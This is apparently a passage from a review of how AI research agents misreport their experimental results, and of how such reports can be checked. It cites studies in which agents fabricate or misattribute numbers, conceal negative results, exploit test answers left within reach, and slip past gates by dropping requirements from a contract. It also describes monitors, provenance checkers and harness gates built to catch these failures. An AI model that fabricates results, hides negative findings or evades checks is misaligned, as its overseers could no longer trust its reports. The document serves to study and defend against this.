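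Zhang and colleagues' "fabricated results" category includes both real fabrication and papers that report a different training setting from the one in the configuration file. In one case of real fabrication, Kimi Code had written the benchmark scores into its program and produced the individual "runs" by adding random variation to them. In another, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs when its files supported only 20.

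Codex may have overclaimed least partly because it planned the fewest experiments, averaging 5.7 per paper compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code. Even so, 41% of Codex's papers had too little evidence for their conclusions. Kimi Code spent only 4.1 hours on a paper despite its longer plans, while Claude Code spent 13. Three agents are too few to establish a cause, but it makes sense that an agent with more planned work than time will have more unfinished work to describe. When a run has to end early, the assistant should amend the plan before it starts writing.

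The rates in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* are much higher. An LLM judge with access to each run's files looked for 45 kinds of failure, including these:

| Failure | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work and didn't fix it | 82.5% |
| The agent exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| The conclusion didn't follow from the experiment | 77.5% |
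| The code differed from the described method | 72.1% |
| The report contained claims that didn't trace to any code or log | 60.5% |

The judge assigned an average of 16 failures to each run, so a high rate for any one kind of failure is less surprising than it looks. Experts labelled 50 of the runs and disagreed with about 15% of the judge's labels. The researchers didn't publish the error rate for each kind of failure, and a label such as "exaggerated" depends more on opinion than a label for a mismatch in a results file. Agents also had a fixed budget, and the researchers can't rule out that running short of it caused some of the failures.

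Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight agents, but the rate of invented results varied. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. Better models may therefore stop inventing results well before they stop overclaiming. In most cases, the file that contradicted the claim was already in the agent's folder, and the agent had not compared the two.

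According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine learning research, found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. This widely cited figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the agents are several generations old. It also includes results that were invalid for reasons other than fabrication, so it isn't a fabrication rate.

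### Why the shadow evaluations look better

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found no misrepresentation in either of the two final papers from their shadow evaluations. A better model can't explain the difference from Lee and colleagues' benchmark, because Claude Opus 4.8 produced both of those papers and also failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in the benchmark.

The studies counted different things:

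| Study | Size | Who checked | What counted as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers | LLM judge | Any failed integrity criterion | 84% |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | 800 runs | LLM judge | Exaggerated findings or concealed negative results | 78% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 117 papers | Two of the researchers | Results or settings that don't match the files | 38% |
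| Shadow evaluations | 2 papers | The researchers | Experiments hidden or misrepresented to improve the story | None |

Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that distorted the record to support a better story. An agent that reported 400 epochs after running 320 would probably not have counted, but it would have failed a criterion in Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

The tasks were different too. In the shadow evaluations, the agents chose their own approach, and when an internal reviewer objected, they could narrow their claims until the paper matched the work. Lee and colleagues' agents had to meet a long list of conditions set by someone else, such as a timestamped plan and training logs for every seed. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. An agent that has not met a condition can say so or write as if it had, so a longer list gives it more chances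 to overclaim.

The coordinating agent in the shadow evaluations also had instructions to double-check its subagents. If it had not caught their five false reports, the papers might have looked much more like the others. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had rules too, and several rounds to review their own work. It may be easier for an agent to doubt a subagent's report than its own, but no study here has tested that directly.

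Two papers are also too few to estimate well how often such papers misrepresent the work. Even if half of them did, two in a row would be clean a quarter of the time. With two clean papers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 78%.

Most of this evidence comes from outside alignment research. The problems in *Into the Unknown* are in physics, chemistry and scientific computing, and the 800 runs cover seven scientific fields. The nearest topic in ResearchArena is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 9 of its 117 papers. One of the two shadow evaluations, on controlling a model's persona, is closer to alignment than any of these. The rates may therefore not apply to alignment experiments. The deception experiment has fewer parts than most of these tasks, so an assistant has fewer chances to misdescribe it. But if the assistant's report defines a deceptive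 answer differently from the scoring script, that alone is enough to change what the 20% means.

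## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

Even when the report and the scoring script use the same definition of a deceptive answer, the 20% may come from the wrong run. To find out how often agents make this kind of mistake, Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the agent's files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in *Into the Unknown*. They excluded 45 that were not results, such as tolerances and other settings. Of the remaining 211, 158 had a proper source, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source.

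The sample contained more easily traced numbers than a typical paper does. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed, meaning they were real values reported as the result of something they didn't belong to. A fabricated number is one that nobody ever produced. Even the six numbers without a source were not necessarily fabricated, because some came from earlier literature and the agents may have worked out others while writing and never saved them.

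The misattributed numbers fall into a few patterns, and each could easily occur in the deception experiment:

| Pattern | Example from the papers | The same mistake in the deception experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A standard deviation of 0.045, reported as a method's error | The spread between seeds, reported as the drop in deception |
| Wrong model | The baseline's score of 0.9992, reported for the new method | The old recipe's rate, reported for the new recipe |
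| Wrong average | One seed's result, reported as the mean of three | Seed 2's rate, reported as the average |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 from one type of encoder, reported for another | The rate on history questions, reported for all questions |
| Unrelated line | A running time of 1.57 seconds, reported as a cost multiplier of 1.57 | A training loss of 0.20, reported as a rate of 20% |
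| Setting | A training setting of 0.1000, reported as a result | The share of new examples in the training data, reported as a rate |

### Misattribution or fabrication

Although 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers matched something in the agents' files, this is weaker evidence of misattribution than it looks. The files hold so many numbers that an invented one will often match by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by shifting the last digits of reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files. At that rate, about 47 of the 53 would have matched even if the agents had invented all of them.

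The patterns are better evidence, because a number reported for the new method is unlikely to match the baseline's score on the same measure to four decimal places by coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line such as a timer, although they don't give a count for each pattern. Both labellers were on the research team, but they labelled 48 of the numbers separately and agreed on 94%.

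Agents do fabricate numbers when a report requires a result that the data don't contain. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing papers in the applied sciences, tested two older models on this. GPT-4o-mini invented a number for every missing result, and GPT-5.2 did so for 73% of them. The invented numbers included p-values and running times. With the system's safeguards on, the share of fabricated numbers across the drafts fell from 21% to 5% for one model and from 13% to 4% for the other.

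Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with another research system in *AutoResearchClaw*, when they removed the part that checks numbers against the experimental record. Five of the ten resulting papers scored well enough to count as accepted, up from three with the check in place, but three of those five contained values that were not in any record.

A team can make unsupported numbers less likely by making it easy for the assistant to leave gaps in a report. If the template has a row for GPU-hours and the log doesn't include them, the assistant should be able to write "not recorded".

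### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious check, searching the agent's files for each number in the report, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples. It can catch a fabricated number only if nothing in the files happens to match, and it can't catch a misattributed number, which is in the files by definition.

Requiring a stored value's labels to share a word with the text around a reported number doesn't do much to prevent false matches. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested a search with this rule on papers from ten code repositories, which held between about 3,000 and 579,000 values each. The search found a match for 95% of the real numbers, and for 91% after they shifted every decimal so that it was wrong.

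The deception experiment would soon have the same problem. Suppose the team's files contain 200 deception rates from different pilots, seeds, judges and scoring rules, spread evenly between 15% and 35%. Each is based on 500 questions, so it can only move in steps of 0.2 percentage points, which leaves 101 possible values in that range. An invented rate in the same range would match at least one real rate about 86% of the time.

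### A checker that compares the context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the agent attached it to. It is ordinary software with no language model in it, and it works in six steps:

1. Extract the claims. The checker takes every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It saves the words around each number or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
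2. Index the result files. It collects every number from the data files and logs, along with identifying words such as the file name and column heading. It leaves out the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number in the agent's own prose doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. Match at the reported precision. A stored value u matches a reported value v with d decimal places if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × u, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
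4. Score the context. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words that identify the stored value, the score is s = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). The top of the fraction counts the shared words, and the bottom penalises long, generic labels that overlap with everything. The checker ignores matches in bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements, and keeps the best remaining score.
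5. Compare with decoys. The checker repeats the search with up to ten slightly wrong values. For 20.4%, these would be 20.2%, 20.6%, 20.0%, 20.8% and so on, out to 19.4% and 21.4%. It then calculates p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of decoys).
6. Give a verdict. The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the smallest possible p is 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09, so the real value has to beat all ten. Any number it doesn't certify should go to a person.

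In one paper, an agent reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two stored values matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, no decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for a "raw-sensor encoder". That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker didn't certify the reported result. The human labels agreed with both verdicts.

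The threshold is low enough to let some misattributed numbers through. Suppose the report gives a "new recipe mean deception rate" of 30.2%, but the only match in the files is labelled "old recipe mean deception rate". The two phrases share four of their five words, so the score is 4 ÷ (√6 × √5), or 0.73. If no decoy scores as high, the checker will certify the old recipe's rate as the new recipe's. In practice the score would be lower, because the checker would use more of the surrounding text. Still, the method is more likely to make this mistake when an experiment compares nearly identical conditions, as alignment experiments often do.

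#### How well it works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed these thresholds before anyone labelled a number. Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) had a proper source.

On the labelled numbers, the context score alone accepted 103, of which 95 had a proper source. Adding the decoy test barely improved precision there, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong values that passed from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoy test would therefore matter most if an agent fabricated numbers.

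The checker's main weakness is that it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, after correcting for sampling. Of the 126 numbers it didn't certify, 80 had a proper source, so a team that treated every uncertified number as an error would usually be wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of the traceable numbers that the checker missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but the context score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several numbers. In 6, neighbouring values had nearly identical labels, so the decoys scored just as well. In the other 18, a different entry, such as a log line, scored higher. An assistant can avoid many of these misses by giving results specific labels and putting fewer numbers in each sentence.

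#### Adding a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the written labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. They compared the methods on the 129 labelled numbers that they hadn't used for tuning:

| Method | Supported numbers accepted, out of 94 | Unsupported numbers accepted, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 94 | 33 |
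| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Language model | 91 | 11 |
| Checker and language model both accept | 51 | 1 |

The checker does better here than its usual one in three because the sample contains so many numbers it had certified. The language model found nearly all the supported numbers. But across all 211 labelled numbers, the checker accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the language model accepted 19 (36%), all of them misattributed.

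Requiring the checker and the language model to agree removed five of the checker's six mistakes without losing any supported numbers. When the language model accepted a number that the checker had not certified, it was right 80% of the time. A team could accept the numbers that pass both checks and have a person look at the rest, starting with those that failed both. The language model can't replace the checker in this setup because it judges matches found by the checker's search.

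#### Differences between agents

The checker produced results for 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents report more traceable numbers, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents.

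That comparison is weak because the sample was chosen so that the checker had certified about 40% of its numbers, which tends to hide a difference between agents. If the checker certified 76% of Astra's numbers at its usual precision, it must have found far more than a third of the traceable ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files rather than more accurate reporting.

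The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as Sol's for integrity, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria to each paper, so it may have checked the headline figures and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand and found that some were traceable and others were in no file. They do not settle on an explanation for the difference between the judge's ratings and the checker's results.

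### Recording the source while writing

This searching is necessary only because nobody recorded where each number came from. An assistant that has just calculated a deception rate can identify the file it used, so recording the source takes almost no extra work.

In Nguyen and Bagci's system, the writing agent puts an invisible tag after each number and writes a recipe, which is a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. The software reruns the recipe and accepts the printed number if:

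|recipe's result − printed number| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

The recipe must also read at least one data file, and every file it reads must be unchanged since the session began, so an agent can't create a file to support its own number. The recipe must not contain the printed number or round any values.

To see how well this works on natural mistakes, Nguyen and Bagci had agents revise papers and randomly sampled 300 numbers the agents had added or changed. Only about 4% were wrong. One agent had found a difference of 48 successes out of 200 attempts and reported it as 48 percentage points instead of 24. People recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors. Rerunning the recipes caught 14, while the search for matching values caught 3.

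The recipes missed two errors, both because the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one case, it counted 14 data series when only 12 were distinct. Every recipe comes with a one-line description of what it computes, which a person or another model can compare with the sentence. An AI auditor working from the raw data caught both of these errors but missed others. Together, the two methods caught all 16 errors.

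#### Letting a script fill in the numbers

The agent can write a placeholder instead of typing the number, and a script will insert the recipe's result when it builds the paper. Nguyen and Bagci tried this on 24 drafts containing 138 planted errors. Agents with no check left 3.1 errors per paper, and agents using placeholders left none. This was a favourable test because every planted error was in a number that already had a working recipe. Agents using placeholders also added about 13 new numbers per paper instead of 31, perhaps because each one needed a recipe.

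Liu and colleagues use a registry of every value the runs produced, which the writing agent can read but not change. The software fills the tables from the registry, then checks the numbers in the text against the values for the same experimental condition. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the software rejects the whole document. Elsewhere, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder. Checking within each condition should prevent the old recipe's rate from being accepted as the new recipe's, provided the software identifies the condition correctly.

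The agent in Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues' *ScientistOne* (2026) starts with an outline in which each factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, score file or citation. The software checks the tags before the agent writes the paper and checks the claims again afterwards, but it removes the tags from the final version. A team that expects outside reviewers should keep the tags, at least in a separate file.

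The index should also mark withdrawn results so that the checker can reject them. If fixing a scoring bug changes the rate from 20% to 28%, the old 20% stays in the append-only log, and a checker could trace it to a real run. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a script checked all 77 quantitative claims in an agent's report against the result files and found no errors. A separate check looked for numbers from before a bug fix.

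### Linking claims to evidence

A recipe shows how the assistant calculated a number, but a reviewer may also want to know which command produced the data and whether anybody checked it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns an agent's session into a graph that shows both. The bottom layer is a copy of the session's messages, commands and outputs. The middle layer consists of evidence nodes, each representing a file or a single action, such as a command and its output. The top layer groups these nodes into phases, such as inspecting the data or stating a conclusion. Labelled links show which action produced a file, which test checked it and which evidence supports a claim.

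The reviewer can start from the conclusion and follow the links back. In one example, an agent added a function to a software library, and its tests passed. It then noticed that the function mishandled missing inputs, fixed this and ran a second test. The agent's final message mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which part of the work. In the deception experiment, a similar graph could show that the assistant had tested the scoring script before its last change but not after.

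Ordinary software copies the session record, but a language model groups the actions and links claims to evidence. Those links can be wrong, so the reviewer still has to open the original record. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two tasks but did not measure how often the links were right or whether reviewers found more errors with it.

In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose recording the link between each claim and its evidence during the work. Each claim gets a log entry with a pointer to its evidence, including the exact table row and the value taken from it. A checker then adds a verdict and its own version number. In their example, an agent claims a score of 87.4 when the results file has 84.7, so the checker records a failure. If a later version of the checker reaches a different verdict,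 it adds the new one and keeps the old one.

Their proposal separates a sentence's link to an earlier draft from its link to evidence, since a sentence can come from a draft without the data supporting it. Every claim in the final report must also have a link to evidence, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label. Without this rule, a reviewer couldn't distinguish an unchecked claim from one that had passed.

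Yin and colleagues propose this design but have not tested it. They acknowledge that a team can't record every scratch file in this much detail, and suggest keeping simple identifiers for most files and full links for selected claims.

### One row and its trail

Here is how the new recipe might appear in the final report on the deception experiment:

| Recipe | Deceptive answers | Questions asked | Deception rate | Runs |
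|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 306 | 1,500 | 20.4% | 0141, 0142, 0143 |

The run numbers let a reader find the log entries, which lead to the rest of the trail:

| Step | Record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The new recipe's model gave deceptive answers to 20.4% of questions, averaged over three seeds" | Whether the sentence describes the number correctly |
| Calculation | 100 × (97 + 101 + 108) ÷ 1,500, with the script that did it | Whether the result rounds to 20.4 |
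| Scores | 97, 101 and 108 deceptive answers, from the score files of runs 0141, 0142 and 0143 | Whether all three runs used the new recipe |
| Scoring rule | The judge's version and prompt; garbled replies stay in the total | Whether the old recipe's answers went through the same scoring |
| Answers | Three files of 500 answers each, with their hashes | Whether any answers are missing or have changed |
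| Training | Seeds 1, 2 and 3; code version 4f7a1d0; new_recipe.yaml | Whether these are the planned runs |
| Prediction | H1, with the hash of the locked plan | Whether the team chose this measure in advance |
| Verdict | Recalculated from the answer files and passed, with the checker's version | Whether anything has changed since the check |

If the assistant reports seed 2's rate, 20.2%, as the average, the recalculation gives 20.4% and the check fails. If it reports 20.4% but describes it as the rate for history questions, the check still passes, and only someone who compares the sentence with the calculation will notice the error. The report's main claim, the difference between the two recipes, needs to be traced separately, to the old recipe's runs as well as the new one's.

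The harness can fill in nearly all of this from the run log. The assistant writes the claim and the calculation, and the team can reuse the same script for every rate in the report.

### A complete trail from a bad experiment

A number can be traced to the run that produced it and still be worthless. In one of the projects that Liu and colleagues describe, an agent compared eight ways of testing a model on small datasets. The experiment was broken and gave a bias of exactly zero for all eight. The paper passed the check against the registry because the experiment had actually produced those zeros. In another version of the project, a person asked the system to check whether the methods gave different results, and the next paper reported real differences between them.

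The trail can expose some faults of this kind. If the scoring script drops the longest replies, the row in the deception report might list 1,380 questions instead of 1,500, and a reviewer would ask about the missing 120. But the trail would not expose other faults, such as a judge that misclassifies skilful lies as evasions. Every entry would be accurate, but the true deception rate would be higher than the reported 20.4%.

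## Enforcing norms in software instead of asking for them

A team that wants every reported number to come from a planned run can write that rule into the assistant's instructions. It can also build a gate, a check in the harness that must pass before work can continue or leave the project. Instructions take almost no effort to write and can cover any norm, including vague ones such as "report honestly". A gate takes effort to build and can only test what software can measure, but the assistant can't forget it or make an exception.

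Instructions are weakest when they are easy to break. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) gave agents past machine learning competitions and left the test answers in a folder the agents could open, with instructions not to use them to develop a method. An automated detector flagged 88% of these runs for letting test data shape the method or exploiting the scoring program. That figure includes agents that tuned their methods to repeated test scores, so fewer than 88% may have opened the folder. A file permission would have kept every agent out of the folder. Clearer wording might not have, since the agents at Arcadia Impact kept resubmitting the same draft after researchers told them to try something new.

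### Sixteen agents with the same norms

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from materials science. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) ran 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 on the same task: finding the best material for storing methane among 12,499 metal-organic frameworks (crystals full of tiny pores). Each agent had up to a week, 1,610 hours of processor time and $280 to spend on the model.

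All 16 agents received the same scientific norms, such as investigating suspicious results and preferring a correct negative conclusion to an inflated record. Kim randomly chose eight of them to also face seven enforced requirements. Two of these requirements set capacity thresholds, and the others covered the soundness of structures, the simulation protocol, the handling of modified structures, a fresh run of the final result, and random audits.

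| Outcome | Enforced checks (8 agents) | Norms only (8 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Reran the main calculation from saved files | 8 | 1 |
| Listed the job behind each reported calculation | 4 | 4 |
| Corrected one of its own earlier results | 6 | 4 |
| Acts of verification, over five measures | 19 | 9 |
| Acts of exploration, over four measures | 10 | 17 |
| Named the same defective entry as the best material | 7 | 8 |

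The difference in reruns is large (p = 0.001), but the rules required that rerun. Excluding it, the verification totals are 11 and 8, so there is little evidence that enforcement made the agents more careful in general.

Enforcing the norms in software improved the record but not the conclusions. Fifteen agents chose the same material, which has negatively charged ions between its layers. Its database entry was faulty because the people who prepared the database had removed these ions along with the solvent, so the simulation treated the gap as room for methane. The faulty entry scored about 207 on the capacity measure, compared with about 199 for the best sound material. One agent in the enforced group reran its calculation with a new random seed, got almost the same value and passed every audit. The only agent that named a sound material had never examined the faulty entry.

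Kim acknowledges that the experiment had almost no power to detect a small improvement in conclusions, because 15 of 16 agents made the same mistake. But these checks had little chance of helping here anyway, because a rerun on a faulty file gives the same wrong answer. At least ten agents noticed something odd about the material and took it as the reason for the high capacity. One calculated that the metal atoms had a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file.

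A different gate, one that ran a charge-balance audit on every material an agent wanted to report, would have stopped all 15. Kim had run this audit before the experiment. It flagged 406 entries, and Kim used it to exclude this entry from the answer key. The agents had a norm about charge balance but not the audit tool. A faulty judge would cause the same problem in the deception experiment. Rescoring the answers with that judge would reproduce the 20%, so the gate has to test the judge.

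### Gates before and after a run

An early system with gates, EviBound, dates from 2025. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested it on eight short computing tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. When the agent had only prompts telling it to reflect on and criticise its work, it claimed success on all eight tasks, and none passed verification. EviBound adds two gates:

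1. Before the run, an approval gate reads a contract that names the run's identifier, the files it must produce and the metrics it must record. The gate rejects missing fields and placeholders such as "TBD", and three agents have to approve the contract.
2. After the run, a verification gate looks up the identifier in MLflow, a program that records experiments. The run must exist, have finished and contain the promised files. If the contract sets ranges for the metrics, the values must fall inside them.

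If a gate fails, the agent gets at most two repair attempts. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The total time for the eight tasks rose from 24 minutes to 26.

The contrast between zero and seven is less impressive than it looks. Verifying a claim meant finding a record in MLflow, and the agent with prompts alone didn't have to record anything there. It may have done some of the work behind its eight unverified claims. Chen also ran each version only once.

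The benefit of the approval gate is also unclear. Chen counts two of the eight tasks as false claims in a version with only the verification gate, yet describes that gate as blocking both. In these cases, an approval gate would have prevented two wasted runs but would not have stopped any additional false claims. The task-by-task results also show that the verification-only version verified the task EviBound blocked, so the block may have been a false alarm.

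### Correcting the agent while it works

By the time a final check finds a fault, a research agent may have spent days building on it. RIDAR, from October 2026, looks for problems during the run. A second agent, the monitor, reads the research agent's log in short windows and keeps notes on the goal, the constraints and the results so far. It then answers 22 questions, such as whether an experiment broke a constraint or whether a claim goes beyond what the records support.

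When the log contains enough evidence of a violation, ordinary software sends the research agent a message at its next pause. When the agent tries to finish, the software keeps the session open until the monitor has reviewed the remaining steps and the final report. The agent can then fix whatever the monitor found, within limits on time and the number of rounds.

Siow and colleagues compared 60 monitored runs with unmonitored runs of the same tasks by the same agents. The average number of violations left at the end was 14.9 without monitoring and 9.4 with it, a 37% reduction. More than half of the reduction came from fewer citation errors and fewer misdescriptions of work the agent had done. RIDAR works more like a well-timed reminder than a gate, because an agent could still finish with problems unresolved.

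The counts come from a more thorough version of the detector, which reads finished records and has a second model verify the findings. On 60 expert-labelled records, 87% of its findings were correct, and it found 83% of the labelled violations. The live monitor has no second model to verify its findings and has to flag violations before the record is complete, so it probably does worse. In the eight pairs where the monitored run ended with more violations, the monitor had missed 85% of the remaining violations. Only a few came from agents ignoring or rejecting its feedback.

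The real improvement may be smaller than 37%, because the monitor and the detector use the same questions and the same main model, so the agents were getting advice on exactly what the detector would count. The main drawback is that a second agent has to read everything the first one does, and the expert-labelled records averaged about 800 steps.

### Deciding what may leave the project

Another approach is to let the agent work freely and control only which results other people may use. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin tested this in *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) on two small workflows. One summarised a published comparison of genetic analysis methods, and the other simulated epidemics. Each workflow had a shared first step and two branches that each produced a result. They planted faults such as outdated inputs and silent numerical errors, which affected 55 of the 120 results in the test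 set. A result counted as released only if the software put its exact version on a release list.

| Policy | Valid results released, of 120 | Invalid results released | Average cost (the study's units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every check and stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Run every check and stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Repair failures, with mandatory checks only | 83 | 37 | 11.1 |
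| Repair failures, with extra checks chosen by estimated risk | 100 | 0 | 19.7 |
| Repair failures, with every check | 112 | 0 | 25.2 |

Isolating and repairing failures produced more valid results, but only the extra checks excluded invalid ones. Under the mandatory-checks policy, a rule was meant to trigger extra checks when a result looked doubtful, but it never did. Adding a language model to choose the repairs made no measurable improvement.

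The risk-based policy releases a result if its estimated probability of being wrong, p, is low enough. Acharya and colleagues set the cost of releasing an invalid result at 150 units and the cost of failing to provide a valid one at 30. A wrong release incurs both costs, so releasing costs 180p on average, while withholding costs 30. The software therefore releases the result when:

p < 30 ÷ (150 + 30) = 1/6

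A one-in-six chance of error is far too high for a claim that might lead a company to deploy a model. If a false safety claim were 50 times as harmful as a missing one, the threshold would be 1/51, or about 2%. The team would also need a reliable estimate of p, which is hard to get for a new kind of experiment.

The zeros in the table come from favourable conditions, because the same team planted the faults and wrote the checks. After seeing the first results, the team also added the policy that ran every check. When it placed about the same number of extra checks at random, three invalid results got through, which is too few to show that choosing checks by risk works better.

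### What gates get wrong

#### False alarms

A gate can be safe because it releases little. One version of the risk-based policy, which ignored the history of a result's inputs, released nothing invalid but withheld 20 of the 40 results in cases with no fault.

*CONFIRM*, the brain-imaging system that locks its plans, has a similar problem. Its gates cover the number of tests tried, differences between scanning sites, statistical power, alternative analyses and replication. It accepted at most 3% of 150 deliberately flawed claims, compared with 23% to 38% for the comparison methods. But it also accepted at most 61% of the claims that published research supports. Some of the claims it didn't accept may be true but untestable with the available data.

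The number checker described earlier would also be too strict to serve as a gate. False alarms do more harm when an agent acts on them, because an agent that accepts every correction may damage work that was correct. About one in eight findings from RIDAR's more accurate detector was wrong.

#### Less exploration

In Kim's experiment, the agents with enforced checks explored less, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). They built 46 modified materials while the other group built 2,207, but most of the 2,207 came from one agent. A trade-off between checking and exploring is plausible because 12 of the 16 agents stopped when they reached their spending limit, and money spent on reruns could not go toward new ideas.

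A team can reduce this burden by applying strict gates only to results it intends to report. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) provides lighter gates for exploratory work. CONFIRM has three standards of increasing strictness, and the team chooses one before seeing the results.

#### Passing without meeting the norm

ResearchLoop's evidence gate allows a claim into a paper only if the required evidence files exist and pass simple checks. In a test on 16 artificial research tasks, the share of unsupported claims fell from about 13% with an ordinary prompt to 5% with the full system (p = 0.08). An earlier version of the experiment, with 225 runs, found no effect from the evidence gate.

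The scoring script counted a sentence as supported if it referred to a file, table, metric or calculation in the project. A sentence could therefore pass even if the file it cited contradicted it. The reports also made fewer claims, perhaps because the agents dropped weak ones or avoided saying anything difficult.

An agent can also pass the gate by removing requirements from its contract. One EviBound contract listed eight metrics, but the training code didn't compute three of them. After the gate rejected the contract, the agent cut the list to five and passed. That was reasonable in this case, but an assistant in the deception experiment could remove the count of evasive answers the same way. The requirements should therefore come from the locked plan, and a person should have to approve any change.

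CONFIRM has two good defences against this. When it corrects for multiple tests, it uses the largest of three counts: the number the agent declared, the number in its history and the number the software fitted, so an agent gains nothing by declaring fewer. If a claim fails, the agent may propose another analysis, but the software rejects any proposal that changes the question, the predicted direction or the thresholds.

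A high pass rate is poor evidence that a gate works. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) recommends testing a gate by fixing the task and a nontrivial claim in advance, measuring scientific usefulness separately, and recording every claim the agent narrows or abandons. It proposes using this test to compare enforcing norms during the run with checking once at the end.

#### Norms that software can't test

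In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct. Ding and colleagues argue that automated discovery is trustworthy when such a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, determines what counts. An alignment experiment has no such verifier for its main conclusion. Software can confirm that the assistant used the planned definition of deception, and it can require a section on alternative explanations. Someone who understands the experiment still has to judge whether the definition captures the behaviour people worry about and whether the assistant filled the section with weak explanations.

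### Gates for the deception experiment

Gates can have bugs too. In a pilot, Kim found more than a dozen faults in which a success signal referred to the wrong thing. One set-up script would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that it had verified the files. Before relying on a gate, the team should test it on a run with a planted fault and on a clean copy of the same run, and confirm that it stops only the faulty one. People also need a way to override false alarms, and they should log the reason when they do.

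The team could start with these seven gates:

| Gate | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A planned run can't start unless its judge, data, seeds and training length match the locked plan | The assistant switches judges or shortens the training | The plan itself is a poor test |
| Training can't start if the training data contain held-out questions, which the assistant has no permission to read | The assistant copies test questions into the training data | The training data contain the same questions in different words |
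| Analysis can't start until each of the six planned runs has 500 scored answers or a logged failure | A run is missing, or the script drops long replies | The judge scores every answer but gets some wrong |
| Scoring can't start until the judge agrees well enough with human labels on answers from both recipes | The judge is harsher on one recipe | The judge fails on a kind of lie that is not in the labelled sample |
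| The report can't include a result unless a script calculated it from the saved answers | The assistant copies a number from the wrong run | The sentence misdescribes a correct number |
| The report can't leave the project unless it states the number of scored runs in the log | The assistant shows the best of 20 runs as if it were the only one | Somebody ran other attempts outside the harness |
| The summary can't call the new model safer without results for evasion, refusals and keeping secrets | The deception rate fell because the model answers less or ignores its instructions | The training caused a kind of harm that nobody tested for |

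## Review by other models and by people

A gate can confirm that the assistant ran the planned experiment and copied the numbers correctly, but a reviewer has to decide whether the results support the conclusion. The cheapest reviewer is another language model that reads the draft. Models that only read the text judge it poorly, but they are much more useful when somebody tests their criticisms on the data.

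### A society of 936 agents

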